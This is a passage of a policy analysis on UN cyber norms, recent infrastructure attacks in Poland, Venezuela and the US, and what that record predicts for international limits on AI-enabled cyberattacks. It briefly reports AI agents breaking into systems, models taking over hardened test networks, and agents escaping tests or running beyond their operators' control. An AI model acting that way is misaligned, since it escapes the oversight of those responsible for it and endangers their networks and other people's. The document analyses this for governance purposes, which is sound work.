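Other cases from 2025 show different gaps in the norms. In July, Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked and non-state hackers had used a previously unknown flaw in its SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. To the extent that this was espionage, 13(f) does not apply. In April, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for about four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers, but 13(f) would apply only if Russia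 had directed or knowingly supported them.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

The clearest test of the norm in a country at peace came in Poland on 29 December 2025. During frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson.

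At each farm, the attackers entered through a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway and did not require a second login step. Many of the machines behind it still had their factory passwords. The attackers deleted the files on some controllers and loaded corrupted software onto others, which made them restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

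The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Between March and July, intruders in its network studied its industrial systems and stole passwords. In December, attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers, but its security software blocked them. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions.

An attack on a second, smaller plant had worse effects but became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile-data network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. The operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heating.

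Norm 13(f) applies differently to these targets. The attackers intentionally destroyed controllers at the farms, which is damage even though the electricity kept flowing, but the norm protects the farms only if Poland counts them as critical infrastructure. The norm applies more clearly to the smaller plant, which briefly stopped producing electricity and heat together. The attempt on the large plant could have affected far more people, but it probably falls outside the norm because it failed.

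Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hijacked routers largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security firms ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* reports that ESET named Sandworm. CERT Polska saw some similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to prove anything. An AI language model had probably written most of the wiping script used against the manufacturer, so the script had no distinctive features to help identify its author.

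The EU and Britain attributed the attack to Centre 16 on 13 July 2026. Britain also said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that the attack "could have caused 500,000 citizens to lose electricity". That is hard to reconcile with the technical findings. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to one plant's heating customers, and the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

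### The Caracas blackout and Iran's attacks on US utilities

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Much of the city had lost power beforehand. President Trump said the lights had gone off "due to a certain expertise we have" (Axios, *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). Unnamed US officials then told the *New York Times* that cyberattacks had caused the outage and disrupted air-defence radars (SecurityWeek, *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*). Most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had none for three days (Goodin, *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, 2026).

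Physical damage may be a simpler explanation for the outage. Photographs and videos show damage to at least three substations, and experts told Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, that this alone could account for the outage. Hurel adds that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from decay. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly credited cyber operations with the intelligence behind the raid (Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*), but that does not show that they caused the blackout.

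If hackers did cut the power, the blackout breached norm 13(f) only if it violated international law, which depends largely on whether the raid was lawful. If the raid was an unlawful use of force, a blackout that served it would be hard to defend as lawful. A government that considers the raid lawful would conclude that 13(f) permitted the blackout.

The United States was also a victim in 2026. After its war with Iran began in February, hackers affiliated with the Iranian government attacked the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment. The Defense Department, the FBI and other agencies reported "operational disruption and financial loss" in several sectors, according to The Record's *FBI, Pentagon warn of Iran hacking groups targeting operational technology*. The agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers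 Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), in April and updated it on 22 July.

In one case, according to a Ukrainian report on the attacks (Syzov, 2026), the hackers disabled the functions that handled critical shutdowns and alarms, so machinery could reach a dangerous state without alerting its operators. In late July, someone attacked the control technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) attributes the recent attacks on American water systems to Iran and describes them as months in the making.

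These attacks probably breached 13(f), even in wartime. Drinking water is among the things the law of war protects most strictly, and an ordinary town's waterworks is not a military target. Iran's best defence would be to argue that operations that only interrupt a system are not legally "attacks", a point on which governments disagree. Denying control of the hackers would help less, because 13(f) also covers operations that a state knowingly supports.

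### What the incident figures show

Overall counts suggest that attacks are becoming more common, but they measure different things. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a UNIDIR report on threats in 2025, gives a total of more than 420 million attacks on critical infrastructure in a year, up 30%. The security firm Forescout published the same total and increase for 2023, so the figure may date from that year. Most events in a count that large are probably automated probes, which are weak evidence of what governments are doing.

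Britain's NCSC handled more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. It believes about 75% of them had links to hostile states, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. This figure is a much better indicator because analysts looked at each incident, but it covers only one country and doesn't separate spying from sabotage.

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, compiled by academics including Ryan Maness and Brandon Valeriano, records 429 incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Most were espionage or short-lived disruption, and a minority aimed to destroy or degrade a system. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traces about three-quarters of the suspected state operations in its public tracker to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That share is partly due to who does the reporting, because Western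 companies and governments publish most of the evidence and have less reason to expose Western operations.

Serious sabotage by states is therefore rare compared with spying, but this does not show that the norms work, because it was already rare before 2015. Governments also have other reasons to hold back. They may fear retaliation, or prefer to keep spying through access that an attack would expose. In 2003, before there was a UN norm, American planners dropped an idea to freeze Iraq's government bank accounts by hacking because they worried about the effect on the world's financial system, according to a later *New York Times* report.

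Measuring the norms' effect requires knowing how states would have behaved without them. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because the Assembly endorsed the norms for all of its members on the same day. Comparing the years before and after is difficult because much else happened, including several wars, a large increase in connected machines and major improvements in detection. Recorded attacks could have increased even if the norms prevented some. The most useful evidence would be internal records of operations that officials rejected because of the norms, but governments keep such records secret.

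### The 2015 US–China pledge

A US-Chinese agreement from the same year is easier to study, because it covered two countries and one kind of activity, and a security company was already counting intrusions. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge left both free to spy for national security. G20 leaders endorsed the same principle that November.

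The security firm FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese state interests. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), it reported that their active intrusions had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. This is probably the largest measured drop linked to an agreement on cyber conduct.

But the timing weakens the case that the pledge caused the decline. The decline FireEye recorded began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have curbed officers who hacked companies for private profit. In August 2015 the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions, so China had a reason to make concessions with or without a norm.

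The figures may also overstate the change. FireEye could count only what it detected, and it suggested that some groups had become more careful and selective. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to China tried to break into an American technology company the day after the announcement.

There is less dispute about whether Chinese hacking resumed than about when. James Lewis, in RUSI's *UN Norms*, writes that the agreement collapsed within months and that the United States did not object when Chinese hackers resumed. FireEye's figures suggest that the lull lasted at least until mid-2016. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and in December of that year the United States charged two members of a group called APT10. Britain, Australia and other allies supported the accusation.

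Lewis attributes the collapse mainly to a disagreement over what "national security" meant. Both governments accepted that they could spy on companies for national security, but China thought national security included building up its technology base. The Chinese government was also unable or unwilling to restrain private hackers.

The evidence suggests that the pledge helped for a while because the United States had made continued theft look risky. The pledge was also far more specific than 13(f), with two parties, a defined type of theft and leaders who had put their names to it, but the two sides still disagreed about one of its phrases.

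### Attribution, sanctions, charges and retaliation

No court or inspector enforces the eleven norms, so victims and their allies have to respond themselves. They usually begin with public attribution, in which a government names the state it considers responsible. Other governments then join in, because an accusation from ten countries is harder to dismiss than one from the victim alone.

Western governments have become quicker to respond jointly to cyberattacks, though not steadily. They took over four years after the 2015 blackout, less than eight months after NotPetya and eleven weeks after Viasat. After the attack on Poland they took six and a half months, during which investigators were still working out what had happened at the smaller plant.

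Governments use the norms most visibly when they attribute cyberattacks. France cited violations of the norms in its first public attribution, and Czechia has done the same, as Hurel notes in RUSI's review of the UN talks. Poland described Russia's actions as violating both international law and established norms in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published a similar appeal in *Cyber / Russia*. But none of the statements on the Polish attack explains how the operation met the conditions of 13(f).

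Sanctions often follow. On 13 July 2026 the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations in what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions. Britain announced sanctions on 24 targets the same day, the first time the two had acted in parallel. Under the EU's agreed principles, a response should be proportionate to factors including an operation's scale, duration and impact (EEAS).

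Neither announcement identifies any of the sanctioned people as an officer of Centre 16, although both blame that unit for the Polish attack. The British list includes senior GRU officers, ten people connected with the media company Rybar, and people behind Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. The British government says Russian intelligence has used passwords stolen by Lumma for espionage. Sanctions on such suppliers may have more effect than sanctions on intelligence officers, because criminals and companies need customers, banks and server providers, whereas an officer in Moscow may have no plans to visit Britain.

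Criminal charges can reveal names, methods and sometimes photographs, but the accused usually avoid arrest. One exception was Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium extradited to the United States in 2018. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation technology, and the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

The later conduct of accused units is the best available evidence of whether any of this works, and it is discouraging:

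- The United States charged three Centre 16 officers in March 2022 over earlier intrusions into energy companies. Less than four years later the same unit, if the EU and Britain are right, attacked the Polish sites.
- Sandworm faced EU sanctions and American charges in 2020, and cut power in Ukraine two years later.
- In July 2025 the EU condemned the GRU's "systematic pattern of malicious behaviour" in EEAS's *Hybrid threats / Russia*. Britain sanctioned GRU officers that month over operations that included the 2015 hack of the German parliament (Arab News' *UK sanctions senior Russian GRU officers over cyberattacks*). A year later both had to sanction GRU officers again.

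These units might have done more without the penalties, and public exposure forces hackers to replace tools and servers. But penalties and exposure have not been enough to make Russia stop. China's behaviour after 2014 is more encouraging, but China faced a threat to its access to the American economy, which it valued and which Russia had largely lost by 2022.

Some governments also hit back. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the first Trump administration reportedly ordered cyberattacks on Iranian intelligence instead of air strikes. The FBI responded more mildly to Volt Typhoon. It obtained a court order and removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked American routers, an operation it announced in January 2024. This deprived the group of equipment without damaging anything in China. Outsiders cannot show that either response had a lasting effect, and Iran's hackers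 were attacking American utilities in 2026.

More states now want offensive cyber capabilities, and Lewis estimates that perhaps fifty countries have them. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026), written for an industry group, describes a growing number of governments shifting from defensive to offensive strategies because other states keep attacking them. Bogaciov warns that this could lead to escalation and weaken trust. The shift also complicates the norms, because a government that keeps hidden access abroad so that it can retaliate is doing what the United States accused China of in 2025.

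### Proposals for an accountability body

One alternative is for a neutral body to determine who carried out an attack. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would investigate attacks and publish its evidence. *Stateless Attribution*, a study that Microsoft commissioned from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics the same year. RAND wanted to exclude governments from membership because outsiders would otherwise suspect the consortium of protecting some of them.

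Polish investigators met several of the problems such a body would face. The attackers had reset the gateways at the farms and erased most of the evidence. Competent analysts disagreed about which Russian group was responsible, even though they had malware to examine. When the EU and Britain finally named Centre 16, their announcements contained no technical proof. An international body would have had to reach the same conclusion from public evidence or persuade intelligence services to share secrets.

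Lewis considers third-party verification technically difficult and politically unacceptable to states. The political obstacle is probably greater. No major power is willing to give up offensive operations, and an investigator able to expose Russia's could also expose those of the United States or China. Governments also want to choose when to make accusations, and one negotiating with its attacker over trade or a ceasefire may prefer to stay silent. An independent finding would take that choice away.

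States have been more open to reporting on themselves. The first OEWG encouraged them to complete a voluntary survey on how they carry out the norms, after Australia, Mexico and other countries promoted the idea. In the second OEWG, the chair proposed a voluntary checklist of practical actions. It had wide support, but states left it out of the final report in July 2025 as part of a compromise over language on new norms, and passed it to the Global Mechanism. A country could complete the whole checklist and still run sabotage operations abroad. Lewis thinks it sets a low bar, since some items require little more than acknowledging a message.

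Lewis would also like states to bring more cases to the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind them. But Russia, China and the United States each have a veto there, so a binding decision against any of them is very unlikely. Lewis's other precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement whose members restrain missile exports and check on one another through shared intelligence. It has had few violations because its members agree that the spread of missiles is dangerous. Governments have no comparable agreement about hacking, which many of them find useful even though they regard it as a threat from others.

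## What the cyber record does and does not predict for AI limits

The attacks on Ukrainian, Polish and American infrastructure since 2015 support a discouraging argument about AI:

1. Major powers have broken the UN cyber norms and paid little for it.
2. They did so because cyber operations are useful, secret and hard to attribute.
3. AI-enabled cyberattacks are also useful, secret and hard to attribute.
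4. Major powers would therefore also break a limit on AI-enabled attacks if it took the same form, a voluntary expectation that nobody enforces.

Each step is plausible, and the conclusion may well be right for some limits. But the argument works only if usefulness, secrecy and difficult attribution caused the breaches and the proposed limit restricts conduct with those features. Publishing a model's weights, for example, is not secret.

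### How far the norms failed

It is hard to dispute that the penalties for breaches were too weak to deter Russia, whose military intelligence service kept cutting Ukraine's power after other governments had imposed sanctions and brought criminal charges. The evidence on other countries is less clear. Much of what victims complain about is espionage and hidden access, which norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, does not cover. Those cases show that governments wrote a narrow norm, not that they broke it. Drafters of an AI limit could try to write a broader one.

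States have also stayed within some limits. Uren (2025) reviews Interface's seven red flags in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?* and observes that states have respected the one against causing injury or death. At that time, there had also been no other disaster like NotPetya, the self-spreading program of 2017. Most of the destructive attacks Uren discusses came from strong states against much weaker ones, the kind of thing bigger states do "when they think they can get away with it". Iran's attacks on American water systems in 2026 do not fit that pattern, though the two countries had gone to war by then.

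Fear of retaliation may explain this restraint better than the norms do. States seem to ignore the norms when an operation is valuable and the victim cannot retaliate forcefully, and to observe them when they have some other reason to be careful. States would probably observe an AI limit in the same form just as selectively, so their compliance would depend heavily on whether they had other reasons to keep it.

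### Why states broke them

Secrecy and difficult attribution probably get too much of the blame. Chinese hacking was secret both before and after the 2015 pledge on commercial espionage, yet detected intrusions fell sharply once Washington had made continued theft look risky. With Volt Typhoon, by contrast, American agencies publicly named China and described what its hackers had done, but this achieved little. Uren points out that Washington was already fighting Beijing over tariffs, critical minerals and AI technology, so its complaints about hidden access were "lost in the noise".

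Knowing the culprit did not guarantee a response to Russian interference in the 2016 American presidential election either. Some people in the United States had benefited from it and did not want to admit it had happened. In both cases the victim had enough evidence to accuse someone, but could not find a response that would hurt the attacker and whose consequences it was willing to accept.

Uren doubts that the people who plan cyber operations care about norms at all, and does not expect a think tank's list of rules to change how states behave. But governments do care about political damage and retaliation, so a better explanation for the breaches may be that the attackers gained more from the operations than they lost from the responses.

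If states break cyber norms mainly because they face few consequences, governments could improve an AI limit's chances by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a violation. If secrecy were the main cause, an AI limit might have to wait for better forensics or for inspectors.

The political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis warn in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) that penalties can also backfire. They recall an experiment in which an Israeli day-care centre began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Sanctions on a few intelligence officers could have a similar effect if a government comes to see them as acceptable in exchange for an operation it wants anyway.

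### What norms can do without enforcement

A norm can be worth having even if some states break it. Finnemore and Hollis define norms, as is standard in political science, as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". A norm therefore needs a group, a behaviour, a reason for calling that behaviour proper, and a shared expectation. The expectation concerns what members *should* do, so a breach does not disprove the norm. But each act of compliance or violation affects what the group regards as acceptable, and breaches that nobody protests against will gradually erode the norm.

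A text alone does not create a norm. In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017), Finnemore writes that American complaints about commercial espionage did not amount to one. A norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles, which state a goal without making clear who should do what. By that test, 13(f) is a candidate for a norm, since it tells states what not to do to infrastructure. "AI should never threaten critical infrastructure" would be only a principle, which governments might prefer because nobody could accuse a particular state of failing to act on it.

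Finnemore and Hollis describe three ways that norms spread. Powerful states can use incentives, such as trade deals or threats of sanctions. Supporters can persuade others with evidence and arguments. And states can conform because they want to belong to a group or keep its respect, which sociologists call socialisation. A government that has publicly endorsed a rule may also feel bound to follow it, since breaking it would look hypocritical.

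China's November 2025 white paper on arms control may be an example. It condemned an unnamed country's "wanton targeting" of critical infrastructure, which Uren treats as a joke, given Volt Typhoon. On Finnemore and Hollis's account, though, other governments can quote the white paper back at China whenever they find Chinese hackers in a power grid. That would embarrass Beijing at most, and so far embarrassment has not led it to withdraw the hackers.

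Norms without enforcement can be useful in at least four ways.

UN cyber norms give governments a common vocabulary, but developing it takes practice as well as a written text. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) finds that delegations to the second OEWG spent the early sessions reaffirming old agreements before moving on to specific proposals. Simulation exercises helped, for example by having diplomats use the directory of contact points in an imagined incident. The number of states that spoke rose from 77 in the first session to 88 in the last, with a notable increase among African states. Talks on AI limits would need more of this groundwork, because governments have not agreed on what "agent", "autonomous" or "uncontrolled release" means.

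Norms also give governments a **basis for naming breaches**. Governments have often cited the UN norms when blaming Russia or China for attacks. An accusation has more weight when the accused country has accepted the standard, and other countries can join in without taking sides in a dispute between two countries.

Norms can influence domestic policy, perhaps more than they influence diplomacy. A government may adopt a norm cynically and then write it into procedures and staff training, after which officials follow it out of habit. For example, if a defence ministry required a legal review before anyone deployed an AI agent abroad, the reviews might continue long after the minister who wanted to impress the UN had left office.

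Finally, norms can lead to **later law**. Finnemore and Hollis describe law and norms as intertwined, since governments can turn an existing norm into a treaty and a treaty can create new expectations. This process has been slow in cyberspace, and most states have yet to publish a legal position. A treaty also doesn't guarantee agreement. Finnemore points to Saudi Arabia, which joined the UN convention on discrimination against women without sharing many of its aims.

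The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict*, written after the fifth GGE failed in 2017, that norms may be more robust when they are not too tightly linked, and that a single UN treaty would have reduced flexibility at that stage. Like-minded states could start with a norm that others joined later, and companies or non-profit groups could lead on technical standards. Progress in one area would not have to depend on progress in the others.

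### What the sceptics got right

Other observers were much gloomier about the 2017 failure. Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, asked whether the GGE process had died and thought the setback might lead the United States to change how it promoted norms. *The UN GGE is dead*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, questioned the whole approach, including the belief that diplomatic consensus can shape what states do in cyberspace. A commentary in Lawfare called it a strategic mistake to have spent so much political capital on explaining how international law applies. It predicted that governments would instead write national doctrines and seek bilateral or regional agreements.

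Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Turning down the heat on cyber norms* gave the best reply to claims that the UN cyber norms process was dead. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) could end only with a consensus report or no report, so when there was no report, outsiders could not tell how much its members had agreed on. The process had also continued after the first group failed, and it did so again after this one.

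But ECFR's doubt was about states' behaviour, and the fact that the talks survived does not resolve it. In a March 2026 RUSI commentary, James Lewis calls the 2015 agreement the "high-water mark" of the UN negotiations. Negotiators kept the text but added no norms in more than ten years of further meetings, while states continued to attack power grids.

The spread of the US–China pledge also supports the sceptics. Beijing later made similar agreements with Britain, Australia and the G20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In 2016 Finnemore and Hollis thought this might be a norm cascade, in which a rule reaches a critical mass of supporters and then spreads quickly. The endorsements did spread quickly, but China's restraint did not last. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, call such conduct "norm signalling", in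 which a state adopts a norm for its reputation, or to gain access to discussions, without changing what it does. The number of governments that sign an AI limit would therefore be poor evidence that it works.

### Where AI resembles earlier hacking tools

The pessimistic argument depends mainly on the usefulness of cyberattacks, which AI makes harder to dismiss. Break-ins are becoming much cheaper and therefore more attractive to governments and criminals. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* gives an early example of military use. In July 2025, Ukraine's emergency response team found malware called LameHug, attributed to the Russian-backed group APT28, that used a language model to generate its commands once inside a system.

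AI does not make attribution easier for victims either, as investigators of the Polish attack found. This matters less if difficult attribution was never the main reason for the breaches.

Nor has AI made the major powers keener on restraint. Sweijs and Romansky list three conditions that help a norm spread. Important states must find it acceptable, others must be able to check compliance, and someone must be able to enforce it. AI norms have so far done poorly on acceptance:

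- In the second OEWG, the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give priority to emerging AI threats, but the United States and Israel opposed discussing them in depth.
- At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations, as Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports.
- The United States did not attend a UN exchange on the same subject that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

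The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise cites great powers' reluctance to make norms together as an obstacle.

Smaller states can sometimes lead. Finnemore notes that Canada and civil society groups won a ban on landmines in the 1990s over the objections of more powerful countries, partly because nobody suspected them of pursuing a geopolitical agenda. Victims can also have special standing, as Estonia did after the 2007 cyberattacks. Australia and Germany might have it now, since OpenAI's agents got into systems in both countries. But a limit on AI that left out the United States and China would not cover the governments with the most say over the leading developers.

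### Where AI is different

The most capable models come from a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese. Earlier hacking tools had no such bottleneck, because any competent programmer could write one. UNIDIR's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) makes the related point that companies make the design choices that shape military systems long before anyone deploys them. A government that wants to restrict what AI can do in an attack can therefore regulate a few firms in its own territory, without having to find out what a foreign intelligence service is doing.

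Developers can also watch how customers use a hosted model. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both voluntarily publishing fairly regular reports on misuse. Uren worried that some people inside the companies would want to look less closely, because finding that Chinese spies use their product is bad news for them. Uren also asked how soon attackers would move to models that American companies could not observe. Less than a year later, the NCSC was describing attackers who used cheap open-weight models.

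Open weights are the main reason to expect only limited help from the small number of AI developers in enforcing limits. Only frontier models are controlled by a few companies, and each capable open release gives more attackers a model those companies can't restrict. Older open models are already about as hard to control as ordinary malware.

Another difference is that AI developers already let government bodies test their models before or soon after release, whereas no state would hand its malware to a foreign laboratory. Sweijs and Romansky suggest that compliance with norms on military AI could be checked by assessing a system's technical characteristics or by monitoring. Secrecy makes both methods difficult, though not necessarily impossible. They cite a project in which Britain and Norway worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon.

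Testing may also fall behind AI capabilities. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the summit in Spain, warns of "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods".

The most hopeful difference is that states share an interest in keeping control of their AI agents. Finnemore and Hollis distinguish contentious norms, which limit something a government wants to do, from norms that solve a coordination problem. The internet's basic communication rules are of the second kind, and computer makers follow them because a machine that ignored them could not connect. A rule that operators must be able to stop their AI agents has elements of both kinds. It restricts states, but a government that loses control of an agent may damage its own networks or start a conflict it did not want.

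Uren thinks Interface's red flags could gain the most support here, since governments want the benefits of hacking without an accidental crisis "because a contractor got excited".

The interest in control competes with the wish for speed. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes a long-standing argument among cyber operators that they must act "at the speed of cyberspace", even in defence. A commander who accepts this will want agents that respond before a person has considered the consequences. Each side in a crisis might want everyone to keep a human in charge but fear being the only one to do so.

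### Twenty years of talks and eight months of progress

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to devise cyber norms. The mismatch is extreme for AI. Governments took eleven years from the first GGE to agree on eleven norms. In the eight months from April to December 2026, AI models went from first taking over a small, weakly defended test network to reliably taking over a hardened one.

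Finnemore and Hollis, writing well before these models existed, thought people exaggerated the problem of speed. Epidemics also grow exponentially and viruses mutate, yet health officials still promote norms and use the urgency of an outbreak to win acceptance for them. The huge number of people involved does not rule norms out either, since carbon emissions are at least as widespread as computers and states have negotiated over emissions.

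The comparison with disease is helpful only for some rules. Handwashing is good advice whatever the virus, but a vaccine for one strain may not work against the next. A requirement to be able to stop every copy of one's agent is like handwashing, because it would still make sense for a model ten times as capable. A limit tied to a particular test score is more like the vaccine because it would need regular updates, which a consensus body is poorly suited to make.

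Diplomats do respond to events. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the spread of language models, the war in Ukraine and other incidents with making the OEWG's discussions more concrete. But the diplomats were responding to what had already happened. The two researchers attribute the group's limited results partly to states' reluctance to develop anything more substantial.

### UNIDIR's paper on military AI

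UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026) examines lessons from ICT security for future discussions of military AI and highlights four areas: convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

These areas have very different records in cyberspace. Confidence-building has produced a working directory of contacts, and cooperation has at least produced agreed expectations about requests for help. The cyber norms have done worst on accountability, so their record there is more a warning for AI than a model to follow. Governments that copied only the successful parts would improve communication between militaries, which is worthwhile, but would not establish a red line.

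Military AI also overlaps only partly with AI-enabled cyberattacks. It includes software that selects targets for missiles, which has nothing to do with hacking, but not criminals' use of downloaded models or company agents that escape from a test.

Experts disagree about how well AI fits the cyber framework. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that governing AI and ICT security together does not clearly fit the framework's five parts (threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building). *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* expresses more confidence in the fit and takes the technology-neutral view. Both can be right, because the framework covers attacks much better than it covers a company's decision to release a model.

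### How the five limits compare

The cyber record is most useful as a guide to AI limits that would require the same agencies to give up the same secret advantages.

| Limit on | How well the cyber record predicts compliance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Well | The same agencies would run the same kinds of operation |
| Autonomy | Fairly well | Outsiders cannot see who approved an attack |
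| Release | Only in part | Publication is visible, and national law can bind companies |
| Capability | Poorly for companies, well for states' own models | Outsiders can test commercial models |
| Control | Poorly | A runaway agent also endangers whoever launched it |

**Targets.** A ban on using AI against hospitals or power grids would apply to the agencies that already break or avoid norm 13(f), and they would have the same reasons to break or avoid the ban. They could also claim that a human, not an AI, carried out the attack. Governments should expect the selective compliance seen since 2015, with breaches concentrated in wartime and against weak opponents. The pessimistic argument is therefore close to right about bans on targets, although a ban could still help victims to name a breach.

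**Autonomy.** No UN cyber norm has required a person to approve an attack, so there is no direct precedent for this limit. But AI-enabled attacks are as secret as other cyberattacks, so nobody could check whether a state kept a promise to require human approval, which makes the promise ideal for norm signalling. If the limit works at all, it will probably work through domestic procedures, which officials may follow because they dislike being blamed for a machine's mistakes.

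**Release.** The market for intrusion software has kept growing despite norm 13(i), on malicious tools, which is a discouraging precedent for limits on releasing AI models. But a government can make release rules binding on its own developers, and anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. Export controls may be a closer precedent than the UN norms. Finnemore describes how states used the Wassenaar Arrangement, a grouping with roots in Cold War security politics, to restrict surveillance technology. Critics said the rules favoured security concerns over the needs of researchers and people who respond to attacks. A limit on releasing AI models could easily repeat that mistake.

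Compliance with limits on the capabilities of commercial models depends on a few companies and the governments that regulate them, and testers can measure the results. The cyber norms had nothing like this, so their failure is weak evidence about how such limits would fare. For models that states train in secret, the cyber record is a good guide, and it gives reason to expect poor compliance.

**Control.** Even the cyber record is mildly encouraging here, since no state is known to have repeated NotPetya. Officials in a hurry might still skip the safeguards. But while a government that sabotages a power grid on purpose has good reason to keep quiet, one that loses control of an AI agent has a reason to admit it, because other states may mistake the escape for an attack and retaliate.

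## How the UN's permanent cyber forum could adopt a limit

The Global Mechanism can adopt a limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks only if all 193 UN members accept it, including those whose intelligence services it would restrain. A state can accept a text by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it. The forum's rules determine when a state can object, and states still disagree about some of those rules.

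### Rules and calendar

The forum's first five-year cycle ends in 2030 with a review conference that decides how the forum will continue, as Rupp (2026) explains in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. Until then, only the yearly plenary can take decisions. Its agenda has five items: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building.

The forum's two dedicated thematic groups meet informally, with some delegates online, and can only make recommendations. They share one week a year unless the chair and the groups' co-facilitators add sessions. States can create more groups only by consensus. According to UNODA, the first group's mandate is to "address specific challenges" in ICT security, drawing on all five agenda items.

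States have not settled how a thematic group's recommendations should reach the plenary. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of machine-generated transcripts of the July meetings, records several views. Singapore read out the founding text, under which co-facilitators report on each group's work and may also pass on draft recommendations. Germany wanted written recommendations if states could agree on them between sessions. The Netherlands preferred oral reports, because negotiating text would use up the groups' time and overburden small delegations. If the Dutch view prevails, thematic groups will not send draft wording to the plenary, and a state that wants to propose a text will have to bring it there itself.

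States also disagree about which lower-level decisions require consensus. China argued that letting the chair choose a group's topics by counting supporters would turn consensus into a kind of voting. Chile thought the groups should seek consensus without needing it at each step of their work. The dispute has already affected appointments. The chair, Egriselda López, named co-facilitators from Australia and Egypt for the first group and from Malaysia and the Netherlands for the second. According to UNIDIR, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that wanted the whole membership to approve these appointments. Belarus said that "an entire group of states" had distanced itself from the procedure. Those states could later raise the same objection to any text the co-facilitators draft.

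Time is also short. South Africa pointed out that states have only four plenaries before the review conference. In July, 40 delegations asked to speak on threats alone, and that debate ran into a second afternoon. The debate on norms started after 3.40 p.m. on 21 July, according to the United Nations transcript, and the chair was closing it when the forum met again the next morning. Most speakers read prepared statements. Nobody could negotiate a five-clause text in such a session, so its sponsors would need to agree nearly all of it beforehand.

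### Who can keep companies and experts out

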